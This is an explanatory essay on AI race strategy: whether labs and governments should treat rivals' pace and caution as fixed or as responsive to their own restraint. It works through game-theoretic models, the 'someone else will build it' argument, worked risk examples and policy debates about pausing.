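# Treating rivals' behavior as fixed or as influenceable in AI safety strategy

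## What it means to treat a rival as fixed or as influenceable

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and their governments are competing too. Many of the people doing this work think it is dangerous enough that it should slow down. Whether a company or country should slow down depends partly on what it predicts its rivals will do if it slows, and whether they would act differently if it didn't.

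Two statements from September 2026 rest on opposite predictions about rivals' behavior. On September 8, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Four days later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, committed his company to a safety measure that no competitor had promised to match. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company permanently, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they would have the right to publish what they find without its editorial control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped that this would encourage a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices push its competitors to adopt them.

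Bessent treated China as a fixed rival, one that will behave the same way whatever the other side does. Amodei treated Anthropic's competitors as influenceable, meaning that their behavior depends partly on what Anthropic does, or on what they believe it will do. Economists call fixed behavior exogenous and influenceable behavior endogenous.

Hardly anyone treats everything a rival does as fixed, or everything as influenceable. Twelve days after ruling out a pause, Bessent announced that the US had proposed a mechanism for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). He could consistently take China's speed as given and its willingness to share warnings as negotiable. Amodei made a similar distinction. Anthropic could take the step on evaluators by itself, but he thought limits on the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry, and then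 between governments. So the useful question is always whether a particular act would change a particular behavior of the rival, such as its speed, openness or safety testing.

### Four ways a choice can reach a rival

The most familiar way one developer influences another is through incentives. When one developer slows down, it changes the others' odds of finishing first and how much they stand to gain by pressing on. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, describes the same mechanism in the opposite direction, where each decision to accelerate puts pressure on everyone else to accelerate.

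A choice can also change what a rival believes. Developers see little of each other's internal work, so they act on expectations, which visible restraint can shift. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) argues for a US pause on AI research partly because it would "signal seriousness to China" ahead of negotiations. But rivals may interpret restraint in different ways. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A competitor could read the proposal as caution or as an attempt to preserve Anthropic's lead.

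Knowledge is a third route of influence, and it works even on a rival that doesn't care about anyone's intentions. Progress reaches rivals through publication, imitation, hiring and theft, which is usually called spillover. On the day of Bessent's remark, US agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had extracted large numbers of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) from American frontier models, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *美财长警告中国AI领先将令美国一切无意义* (2026). Spillover can spread safety as well as capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects competitors to pick up safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A leader can therefore affect how fast a rival moves even when the rival is determined to race, because part of the rival's speed comes from the leader.

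Last, a choice can change the rules that bind both sides. Amodei asked governments to require other companies to accept evaluators too, and he notes in his second essay that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated similar steps across the industry. The order of events does not prove that Anthropic's example caused this, but it does show how a company that cannot persuade a competitor may still persuade the legislature that governs them both.

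An influenceable rival may still respond to restraint by speeding up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a group of labs in which one commits to a slower pace and the rest choose their best response. When the labs start out roughly alike, the others slow down only if the prize for winning, divided by the stake, exceeds N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. Below that threshold they speed up. The threshold is 3 for three labs and 15 for five. The paper's baseline has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small act of restraint gets no response, while a larger one makes the others slow down.

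### Two games that look alike

In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a reaction function gives a player's best choice for each choice the other might make. In a simple case from the RAND study, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one that skimps on safety, without knowing what the other has picked. Exactly one of them builds AGI first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared penalty, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

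Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the shared cost is 1. At equal speeds, each country has an even chance of winning. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates has a one-in-four chance. The table below shows the expected payoffs, with Country 1's first in each cell.

| Shared cost 1 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
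| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating whether Country 2 holds back (7 rather than 6) or accelerates (5 rather than 3). Its reaction function is therefore flat, meaning that it accelerates whatever Country 2 does. The same is true of Country 2, so both accelerate and get 5, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual acceleration is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each country's choice is the best it can make given the other's.

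Now raise the shared cost to 4 and leave everything else alone.

| Shared cost 4 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The best reply to acceleration is still acceleration (2 against 0), but the best reply to restraint is now restraint (6 against 4). There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one in which both race and one in which neither does. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. The second name comes from a story, told in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, about two hunters who lose sight of each other. They can catch a stag together, which both prefer, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who keeps after the stag while her partner goes for a hare gets nothing, so each should keep after the stag only if she expects the other to.

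In general, the RAND game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game when it is less than c. A and B are the values of coming first and second, x is the chance that a country wins while holding back against an accelerating rival, and c is the shared cost. The product (0.5 − x)(A − B) is what a country gains, before counting the danger, by accelerating while the other holds back. It equals 2 in both tables.

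The two games differ in whether a developer would still race if it were certain that the others had stopped. Public discussion tends not to distinguish them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer slowing together while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies and quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes the competitive pressure against slowing unilaterally. Both descriptions fit either table.

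*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that building alone would not be better than joint restraint for anyone who takes the danger seriously. In its model, neither side building yields zero. A side that builds alone wins W with probability 1 − p and causes a catastrophe worth −D with probability p, so building alone is worse than joint restraint once p exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. A commenter objected that the prize may be much larger than the model assumes, since a leader could see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The two sides may also disagree about the odds. If one government thinks building is better whatever its rival does, it will accelerate,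 and a rival that would prefer joint restraint will expect this and accelerate too.

Both models also assume that a side gains no safety by slowing down alone, because its rival's haste exposes everyone to the full danger. This makes racing the best response to a racing rival in both models. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who has long doubted this picture, listed facts that could change the game in a 2023 essay for TIME, including how much safety a side gains by going slower and how others respond. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. If she is right, a country might do best to slow down even against a rival that never will. Bessent's conclusion does not follow from his premise that China will not pause without a further claim about what a country would lose and gain by slowing down alone.

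### A given strategy can be a plan for responding

In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other's strategy as given. When both players choose once and simultaneously, this amounts to treating the rival's behavior as fixed. But AI development goes on for years, and in a game with many rounds a strategy is a complete plan that can include responses to what the other side does. One example, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is to hold back until the other side accelerates, then accelerate forever. A player who takes that plan as given can still influence the rival's behavior, because the rival will hold back only as long as the player does.

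Abraham and colleagues extend their game so that AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game, and until then both countries can revise their pace. In the first table, the prisoner's dilemma, each country expects 6 if both follow the grim trigger, ignoring any profits along the way. A country that breaks away gets 7 if AGI arrives in that same round, and 5 if it arrives later, when both are racing. Breaking away therefore has a higher expected payoff only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above one half. If the chance is lower, two countries that would certainly race in a one-off game can sustain restraint, with each taking the other's plan as given.

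The threat works only if the other side notices the breach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible to a rival only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before the rival responds, which makes breaking an arrangement to go slow more tempting. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett also build detection into their proposal for AI developers. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers are notified and pause too.

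### Who has to choose

Companies control their own pace, what they release and publish, and whom they let in to inspect them. They have less control over joint action. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Their rivals are mostly other companies, including some under the same government, and shared rules are a comparatively direct way to influence those.

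For a government, the rival is another state. A government can regulate its own developers, restrict exports and negotiate, but no legislature can bind both states. The RAND model assumes that each country sets the pace for its companies. In practice, the US government and the American labs make separate decisions, and each may cite the other's rivals as a reason not to slow down.

Safety organizations control their advice, their evaluation work and the design of the agreements they propose, but not the leading models or the law. Their assumption about rivals shapes all three kinds of work. Lifland's AI Futures Project would have the US pause and then try hard for an international deal. If the deal fails and China seems determined to race, the project would have the US resume development as slowly as it can without losing. This plan starts by treating China as influenceable and includes conditions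 for changing that assumption.

### Two ways to be wrong

One error is to hold back when the rival will not respond by doing the same. In the second table, a country that holds back while the other accelerates gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by accelerating too. Its chance of coming first falls from one half to one quarter, and the danger stays the same. President Trump warned of this error when he objected that slowing down would help China catch up.

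The opposite error is to start or intensify an avoidable race. If both countries in the second table would have held back given some assurance, but each accelerates because it assumes the other will, both end up with 2 instead of 6. A wrong guess is enough to cause this, even without any hostility.

Under the RAND payoffs, holding back gives a country the higher expected payoff when the probability that its rival also holds back exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost. This threshold is one half when the shared cost is 4 and one quarter when it is 8. When the shared cost is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the threshold is 2, so holding back never has the higher expected payoff. The calculation treats the probability of the rival's restraint as fixed. If holding back would itself make the rival more likely to hold back, the case for it is stronger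 than the formula suggests.

Wrongly treating a rival as influenceable is easier to detect than wrongly treating it as fixed. If a government holds back and its rival doesn't, the rival will pull ahead and critics will point this out. But when a government races against a rival that would have stopped if it had held back, the rival keeps racing, so the government's prediction appears correct.

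## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to hold the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

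People reasoned this way long before AI. In an essay that appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Critics of climate policy say much the same about cutting emissions. Rendall (2015) answers in *Carbon leakage and the argument from no difference* that even if the argument justified high emissions in rich countries, it could not excuse business as usual.

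### What the argument needs

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises: a rival will reach the same capability at about the same time, the rival will be no more careful, and one developer's restraint will not change what the rival does. If all three are true, a developer that holds back barely delays the technology and leaves it in no safer hands, so the developer might as well build it.

The premises show at most that a developer might as well go ahead. Concluding that restraint does harm requires a further premise that the rival is less careful, which Anthropic's policy adds when it mentions weaker protections. An argument for speeding up must also show that beating the rival is worth the safety the developer gives up to do it.

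If the rival is far behind, holding back gains time, up to the length of the lead. If the rival is more careful, holding back gains little time but puts the technology in safer hands. If the rival responds to restraint, the effect of holding back depends on whether the rival slows down or speeds up.

The premise about care is weak because every developer can believe it is more careful than the others. In her essay for TIME, Katja Grace imagines a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One person thinks that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint and would be less careful, and Bob can think the same about him.

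A valuable technology can go unbuilt even when it is feasible. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that the world has held back out of caution or ethical concern. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though they never explicitly agreed to abstain and Grace thinks both would make them more competitive. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. AI is harder to hold back, because companies are already building it.

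### Counting the rival's response

A developer that slows down changes the risk directly, and may change it again through its rival:

total effect = direct effect + (the rival's response × what that response is worth)

If R is the risk of catastrophe, x is the number of months by which the developer slows, and y is the month in which the rival would arrive, then dR/dx = ∂R/∂x + (dy/dx)(∂R/∂y). The direct effect, ∂R/∂x, is how much the risk changes for each month of slowing if the rival's date stays fixed. The response, dy/dx, is how many months that date moves for each month of slowing, and ∂R/∂y is how much the risk changes when the date moves by a month.

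Treating the rival as fixed means setting dy/dx to zero. This does no harm when the rival is so far behind that its date hardly affects the risk, but it can be badly wrong when the rival is close. The formula also shows that a rival's response may cancel only part of the benefit. Similarly, if a country cuts its emissions by ten tonnes and factories elsewhere emit three more as a result, total emissions still fall by seven.

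Economists have a standard way to predict the direction of the response. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983; journal version 1985) considers a firm that competes more aggressively by cutting its price or raising its output. A competitor's response depends on how this changes its marginal profitability, the extra profit it would make by becoming slightly more aggressive itself. If marginal profitability rises, the competitor becomes more aggressive too, and the firms' choices are strategic complements. If it falls, the competitor becomes less aggressive, and the choices are strategic substitutes.

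Let B's profit be π(a, b), where a and b measure how aggressively firms A and B compete. As a increases, the b that maximizes B's profit rises if ∂²π/∂a∂b is positive and falls if it is negative. This direction doesn't depend on B's total profit, so A's restraint could leave B much better off without giving B any reason to restrain itself.

Suppose AI lab A slows down by a month. If its rival B has been skimping on safety tests only to keep up, B now has time to run them. A's caution then encourages caution from B, which makes the labs' choices strategic complements. But if B had little hope of coming first and now has a real chance, B has more to lose from a month's delay than it did before. In that case A's caution discourages caution from B, and the choices are strategic substitutes.

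Knowing that labs compete on speed doesn't tell you whether their choices are strategic complements, where rivals slow down if one lab does, or strategic substitutes, where they speed up. Bulow and colleagues show that competition on price and competition on quantity can each involve either, depending on the demand for the product. They also show that a firm's initial decisions should depend on which case it is in. When choices are complements, a firm does best to underinvest in fixed costs, because competing less aggressively leads its rivals to do the same.

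### Two labs and a six-month delay

In an invented example, lab A would build a dangerous new system in month 24 and lab B in month 27. The risk of catastrophe starts at 10% if A is first and 20% if B is first, because B is less careful. It falls by one percentage point for each month the first system is delayed past month 24, because safety researchers use the time. If neither lab changes course, A is first and the risk is 10%.

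Now A slows by six months and would arrive in month 30.

| Lab B's behavior | First to arrive | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| B carries on as before | B, month 27 | 17% |
| B loses spillovers from A and slips by two months | B, month 29 | 15% |
| B also slows by six months | A, month 30 | 4% |
| B speeds up by two months | B, month 25 | 19% |

With B fixed, A's slowdown raises the risk by seven points, which is the direct effect. If B slips by two months, its response lowers the risk by two points, and if B speeds up by two months, its response adds two. If B matches A's slowdown, its response lowers the risk by 13 points, far more than one per month, because it changes who comes first. The risk falls from 17% to 14% as B's date moves from month 27 to month 30, then drops another ten points once B is behind A. The derivative version of the formula holds only for small changes, so it doesn't apply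 when the order changes.

A will rarely know how B will react. Suppose B matches the slowdown with probability p and otherwise carries on as before. The expected risk is then 4p + 17(1 − p), which is below 10 only if p exceeds 7/13, or about 54%. If B would slip to month 29 when it doesn't match, the threshold falls to about 45%. If it would instead speed up to month 25, the threshold rises to 60%.

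Slowing by six months can also be worthwhile without a matching slowdown, if another premise is wrong by enough. If B's dates don't change, slowing is worthwhile when B's risk starts below 13% instead of at 20%, so it can be worthwhile even if B is slightly less careful than A. It is also worthwhile if, through spillovers, each month of A's delay delays B by more than half a month, because A then stays ahead.

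The choice also depends on how much each month of delay reduces the risk. If each month cut it by more than three and a third points, A should slow by six months even against a fixed B. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that delay is valuable. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to do safety work with each generation of systems. Legislation and international agreements also take time, and better AI cannot easily speed them up. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing capabilities slows safety as well. Both sides can be partly right, in which case a month of delay allows some extra safety work, but less than a month's worth.

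### Spending a lead

Lab A could use part of its lead for safety by slowing by two months instead of six. It would arrive in month 26, still ahead of B, and the risk would fall to 8% even if B's schedule stayed fixed. A can slow by just under three months and still arrive first. If B also loses a month of progress for every three months A slows, as in the spillover row of the table, A can slow by almost four and a half months and bring the risk close to 5.5%.

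This relies on the rival keeping to its schedule, even though it seems to avoid any guess about the rival's response. If B noticed the two-month slowdown and sped up enough to arrive in month 25, it would be first and the risk would be 19%. A also has to know how far behind B is. If B were equally likely to arrive in month 25 or month 29, slowing by two months would raise the expected risk from 10% to 13.5%.

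In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that American safety laws would reduce the country's lead only slightly. In late 2025 he put the US advantage in computing power at about tenfold, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. The laws under discussion, such as California's SB 53, mostly required companies to disclose their safety policies and test for dangerous capabilities. He estimated that such rules might add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8. By his conversion of computing power into time, that would shorten the US lead by less than a week. Selling advanced chips to China, by contrast, could cut the advantage to about twofold.

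Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replied that the direct cost of a rule is a poor guide to how much it slows a company down. Facebook's legal department is about 2.5% of its staff, but the post argues that it strains the business far more than that. Alexander also assumed that China would be content to follow closely behind, but the post points out that Beijing can redirect capital very quickly if it changes its mind. These are good objections, though the hidden costs would have to be large to matter. At Alexander's rate, even a 10% increase in training costs would mean a delay of two weeks to a month, which would be serious only in a race close enough for a month to matter.

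A company that slows down alone can't use its country's full lead. If it is three months ahead of another American lab and a year ahead of any Chinese one, it can give up only three months before the other American lab overtakes it. A law that slowed all American labs equally could use more of the one-year lead.

### Whether racing is the best reply to a racer

Even if a rival is going to build, building first might not be the best reply. Grace's 2022 essay illustrates this with a game in which a player spends 1 unit to build, and a player that builds alone takes 10 from the other. If there is no danger, this is an arms race, and building is always better. If building is certain to destroy everyone's 10 units, a player should abstain even when the other builds, because building would only lose it 1 more unit.

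With a 50% chance of destruction, this is an assurance game. A player does better to build if the other builds (−6 rather than −10), but to abstain if the other abstains (0 rather than −1). The type of game depends on the chance of destruction, as it depends on the shared cost in the RAND study. Below 45%, Grace's invented payoffs produce an arms race. Above 90%, abstaining is best whatever the other player does, which never happens with the RAND payoffs.

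She also built a model in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and half of one player's safety work carries over to the other. The rival puts everything into capabilities. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though this reduces its chance of winning from 50% to zero. Although the rival's behavior is fixed in this model, the player's work makes what the rival builds safer. It gets the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than an even chance of winning with little safety.

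Grace includes a friend's reply that the rival may ignore the safety research and may have worse values. The model's conclusion does depend heavily on the half of that research that carries over to the rival, since a developer whose rival would ignore it has much less reason to give up the lead.

Many people infer that a rival will race from the claim that racing is in its interest. On her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, Grace points out that whether a rival races and whether racing is in its interest are separate questions. For example, rival cities could rush to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses held treasure or enemy soldiers. A city that saw this would not yet have a reason to drag in a bigger horse. If a rival is racing because it has misjudged the danger, evidence might change its mind. But it might stay mistaken, and then its haste is just as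 dangerous to everyone else.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two writers who think restraint is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also realize that a lag of months could become permanent. Each would then be tempted to break any agreement and afraid that the other would break it first. Hunter Ash added that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but a country that has honored a pause has no effective response if a rival secretly builds a well-aligned system.

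The post replies that the fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that builds alone doesn't lose. This is correct, but the fear raises how confident each side must be that the other will show restraint. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. In the post's model, if losing is as bad as winning is good, restraint is the better bet once the other side's chance of restraint exceeds 44%. If losing is three times as bad, the threshold is 62%. Ash has given a strong reason to want verification, but he has not shown that, at this level of danger, racing is best whatever the other side does.

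How bad it is to lose an AI race depends on how suddenly AI advances. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander observes that nobody won electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power. If AI is like them, a country two years behind has slightly worse AI. Coming second would be a disaster if AI improved itself explosively past some threshold, but he thinks nobody could control it then. He objects to people who dismiss alignment by saying AI is an ordinary technology and then dismiss delay by saying America has to win. His argument is weaker in intermediate cases, where AI advances over months instead of overnight and a modest lead still brings a large military advantage.

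### Whether the rival is certain to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the case for racing and revise its payoffs step by step. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon and would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. The table shows a country's payoff in each outcome. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the other races |
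|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is an assurance game, and the paper concludes that racing is in nobody's interest. But in the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back. The two are equal if the other country holds back, and racing is better if the other country races. With these payoffs, the danger of a race is not enough to make restraint worthwhile, so the paper's conclusion depends on cooperation or deterrence being available.

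Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no opponent is certain to race no matter what, and they decline to say whether a country should race against one that was. They argue that, as of 2025, governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between labs and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. A country that starts racing may also convince its opponent that it has to race too. These are good reasons to doubt that a race is inevitable, but the evidence is about conditions in 2025 and doesn't show how much a rival would slow down if a country held back.

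*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, gives an example of spillover despite secrecy. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept the methods behind it secret. But the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later.

Leaks like this support the replacement argument's premise that a rival will arrive at about the same time, but undermine its premise that the rival's date is independent of the leader's. In the two-lab example, when A slowed by six months, B was delayed by two and still came first. Leaks alone justify a long slowdown only if they are large enough to keep the follower behind.

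Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking equipment, where success depends on industrial capacity and know-how that is hard to copy. They also acknowledge that AI that improves itself could make a small lead grow, but they doubt it would grow for long, because returns tend to diminish and hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. If they are wrong about that, a few months' lead could matter much more than they think.

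### What safety organizations should do with the argument

The replacement argument is that an AI lab will fill a job anyway, so a careful person had better take it. It comes up whenever a safety organization decides whether to help staff a lab, and it is the usual defense of doing so. In a 2022 essay, also released by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander mocked the closeness of safety organizations and AI labs by imagining a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties.

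This defense works best for an ordinary recruit. If the next candidate would have been just as productive, the recruit hardly changes the lab's speed, and any extra care they bring is a gain. An exceptional researcher is harder to replace and so speeds the lab up more. In the two-lab example, a team that cut the risk from A's system by one point would achieve nothing overall if it also made the system arrive a month earlier, assuming a month is worth the same before month 24 as after it. If B came first, the team's work would help only if B used it.

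Publishing safety research that also improves capabilities involves a similar tradeoff. A paper that speeds up both labs by a month should be published only if it cuts the risk from whichever lab wins by more than a point. A paper that speeds up only B seems to add no risk at first, because B can gain almost three months without changing who comes first, but a few more weeks would then double the risk. An organization that judges each paper separately could miss this combined effect. Grace suggests a journal that would record who made a discovery while withholding the details, so that researchers could get credit without helping competitors. She says the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues did something like this in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

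For organizations that campaign for a pause, the example favors a conditional one. If A pauses for six months by itself, the expected risk is 17 − 13u percent, where u is the probability that B follows. If A pauses only when B agrees to, the expected risk is 10 − 6c percent, where c is the probability that B agrees. The conditional pause never raises the risk above 10%. If B has a 50% chance of agreeing, a unilateral pause is better only if the chance that B would follow is above 77%. Pause AI, which Alexander calls the most extreme group of this kind, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that would include China.

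This comparison assumes that A can check whether B keeps its promise, and that somebody makes the offer. If each lab waits for the other to propose a pause, c could be close to zero. A unilateral pause would then be better whenever B's chance of following is above the original 54%.

Which lab an organization tries to persuade also matters. Grace complains that people who ask what "we" should do about AI usually mean the United States or the AI safety community. She points out that if the US would slow down if not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose slowing down together. The two-lab example supports her. If B, the follower, slows by six months first and A ignores it, the risk stays at 10%. If A responds by slowing for six months too, the risk falls to 4%. The follower can therefore slow first without raising the risk, but the leader can't once it has used up its lead.

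Organizations must also decide whether to treat political support for a slowdown as fixed. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's policy, defended its new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong. One commenter estimated that about 60% of the safety community's talent and funding had gone into evaluating models and tying commitments to the results, and argued that more of it should have gone into campaigning for a slowdown. Another thought the estimate was too high. Karnofsky replied that political will to slow AI had fallen well short of his hopes, and that this counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. A critic objected that political will was not "a totally exogenous oh-well thing", and that Anthropic could help create it by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable.

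The policy change may itself affect Anthropic's rivals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI expected the change to influence other companies and worried that they would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Even if no competitor would have followed Anthropic's example had it kept its promise, some might now abandon promises of their own.

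## Models in which developers choose how much safety to give up

In the two-lab example, each lab's level of care was fixed. B was less careful than A, and nothing A did could change that. Several game theorists have built models in which developers choose how careful to be, knowing that precautions will slow them down and that their rivals face the same choice.

### How the follower limits the leader's caution

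Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team in the model has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

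A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who succeeds if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Undercutting is therefore worthwhile when

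s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

So the leader can stay ahead only if its safety is at most Δ/e. With a gap (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, that limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that level the follower expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it undercuts or not. If the leader tried 0.5, the follower could win with safety of almost 0.3, and so expect a payoff of almost 0.3 instead of the 0.25 from letting the leader win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

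The follower never builds anything in this equilibrium, but its expected reaction still determines how careful the leader is. If the leader chose complete safety and the follower's safety stayed fixed at its equilibrium level of 0.2, the follower would win and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%. But if the follower saw the leader irrevocably commit to complete safety, it could win with safety just below 0.8, and cutting safety further would only endanger its own project. The chance of disaster would then fall to about 20%. The leader would lose the race, but its expected payoff would still be about 0.4. If the gap between the two were narrower, the leader would gain from the commitment. It would have to be unable to back out, though, because it could retake the lead by cutting its safety very slightly.

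The follower's response helps because safety levels are strategic complements in this model, meaning that when one team is more careful, the other has less reason to cut safety. The result depends on the higher score always winning and on fixed capabilities, which means a leader's restraint can't slow the follower's research by reducing spillovers.

### What rivals know, and how much a small lead matters

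Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

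A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are strong. Disaster is generally more likely when capabilities are public, but the reverse can be true when enmity is low and capabilities don't vary much. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, two teams have a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and a 67% chance when both capabilities are public.

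Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the better performer always wins. In their model of two states, a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, and state i beats state j with probability

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)),

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant. The parameter m is decisiveness, which measures how much a small advantage in performance matters. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. If m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

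In the main example, with enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Public information is dangerous when two states are closely matched, but such states gain less by cutting corners in a less decisive race (lower m). A safety organization that wants labs to disclose their capabilities would therefore have a better case early in a technology's development, when luck matters more.

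Safety choices are complements in this model at any level of decisiveness, meaning that a state's best choice rises with its rival's. If the rival's safety sⱼ is fixed, a state's best choice is (1 − enmity) × sⱼ + 1/(mPⱼ), up to a maximum of 1, where Pⱼ is the rival's chance of winning. When the rival is more careful, the first term rises, and the second rises too because the rival is less likely to win. Two evenly matched states that know each other's capabilities each choose safety of 2/(m × enmity). With enmity of 0.9, that is 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.74 when m is 3. In the original model, evenly matched teams with any enmity take no precautions.

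Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model to states that care about disasters to different degrees. They expect democracies to care more than autocracies, and find that a democracy would choose less safety against an autocracy that takes few precautions than against another democracy. They also consider races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

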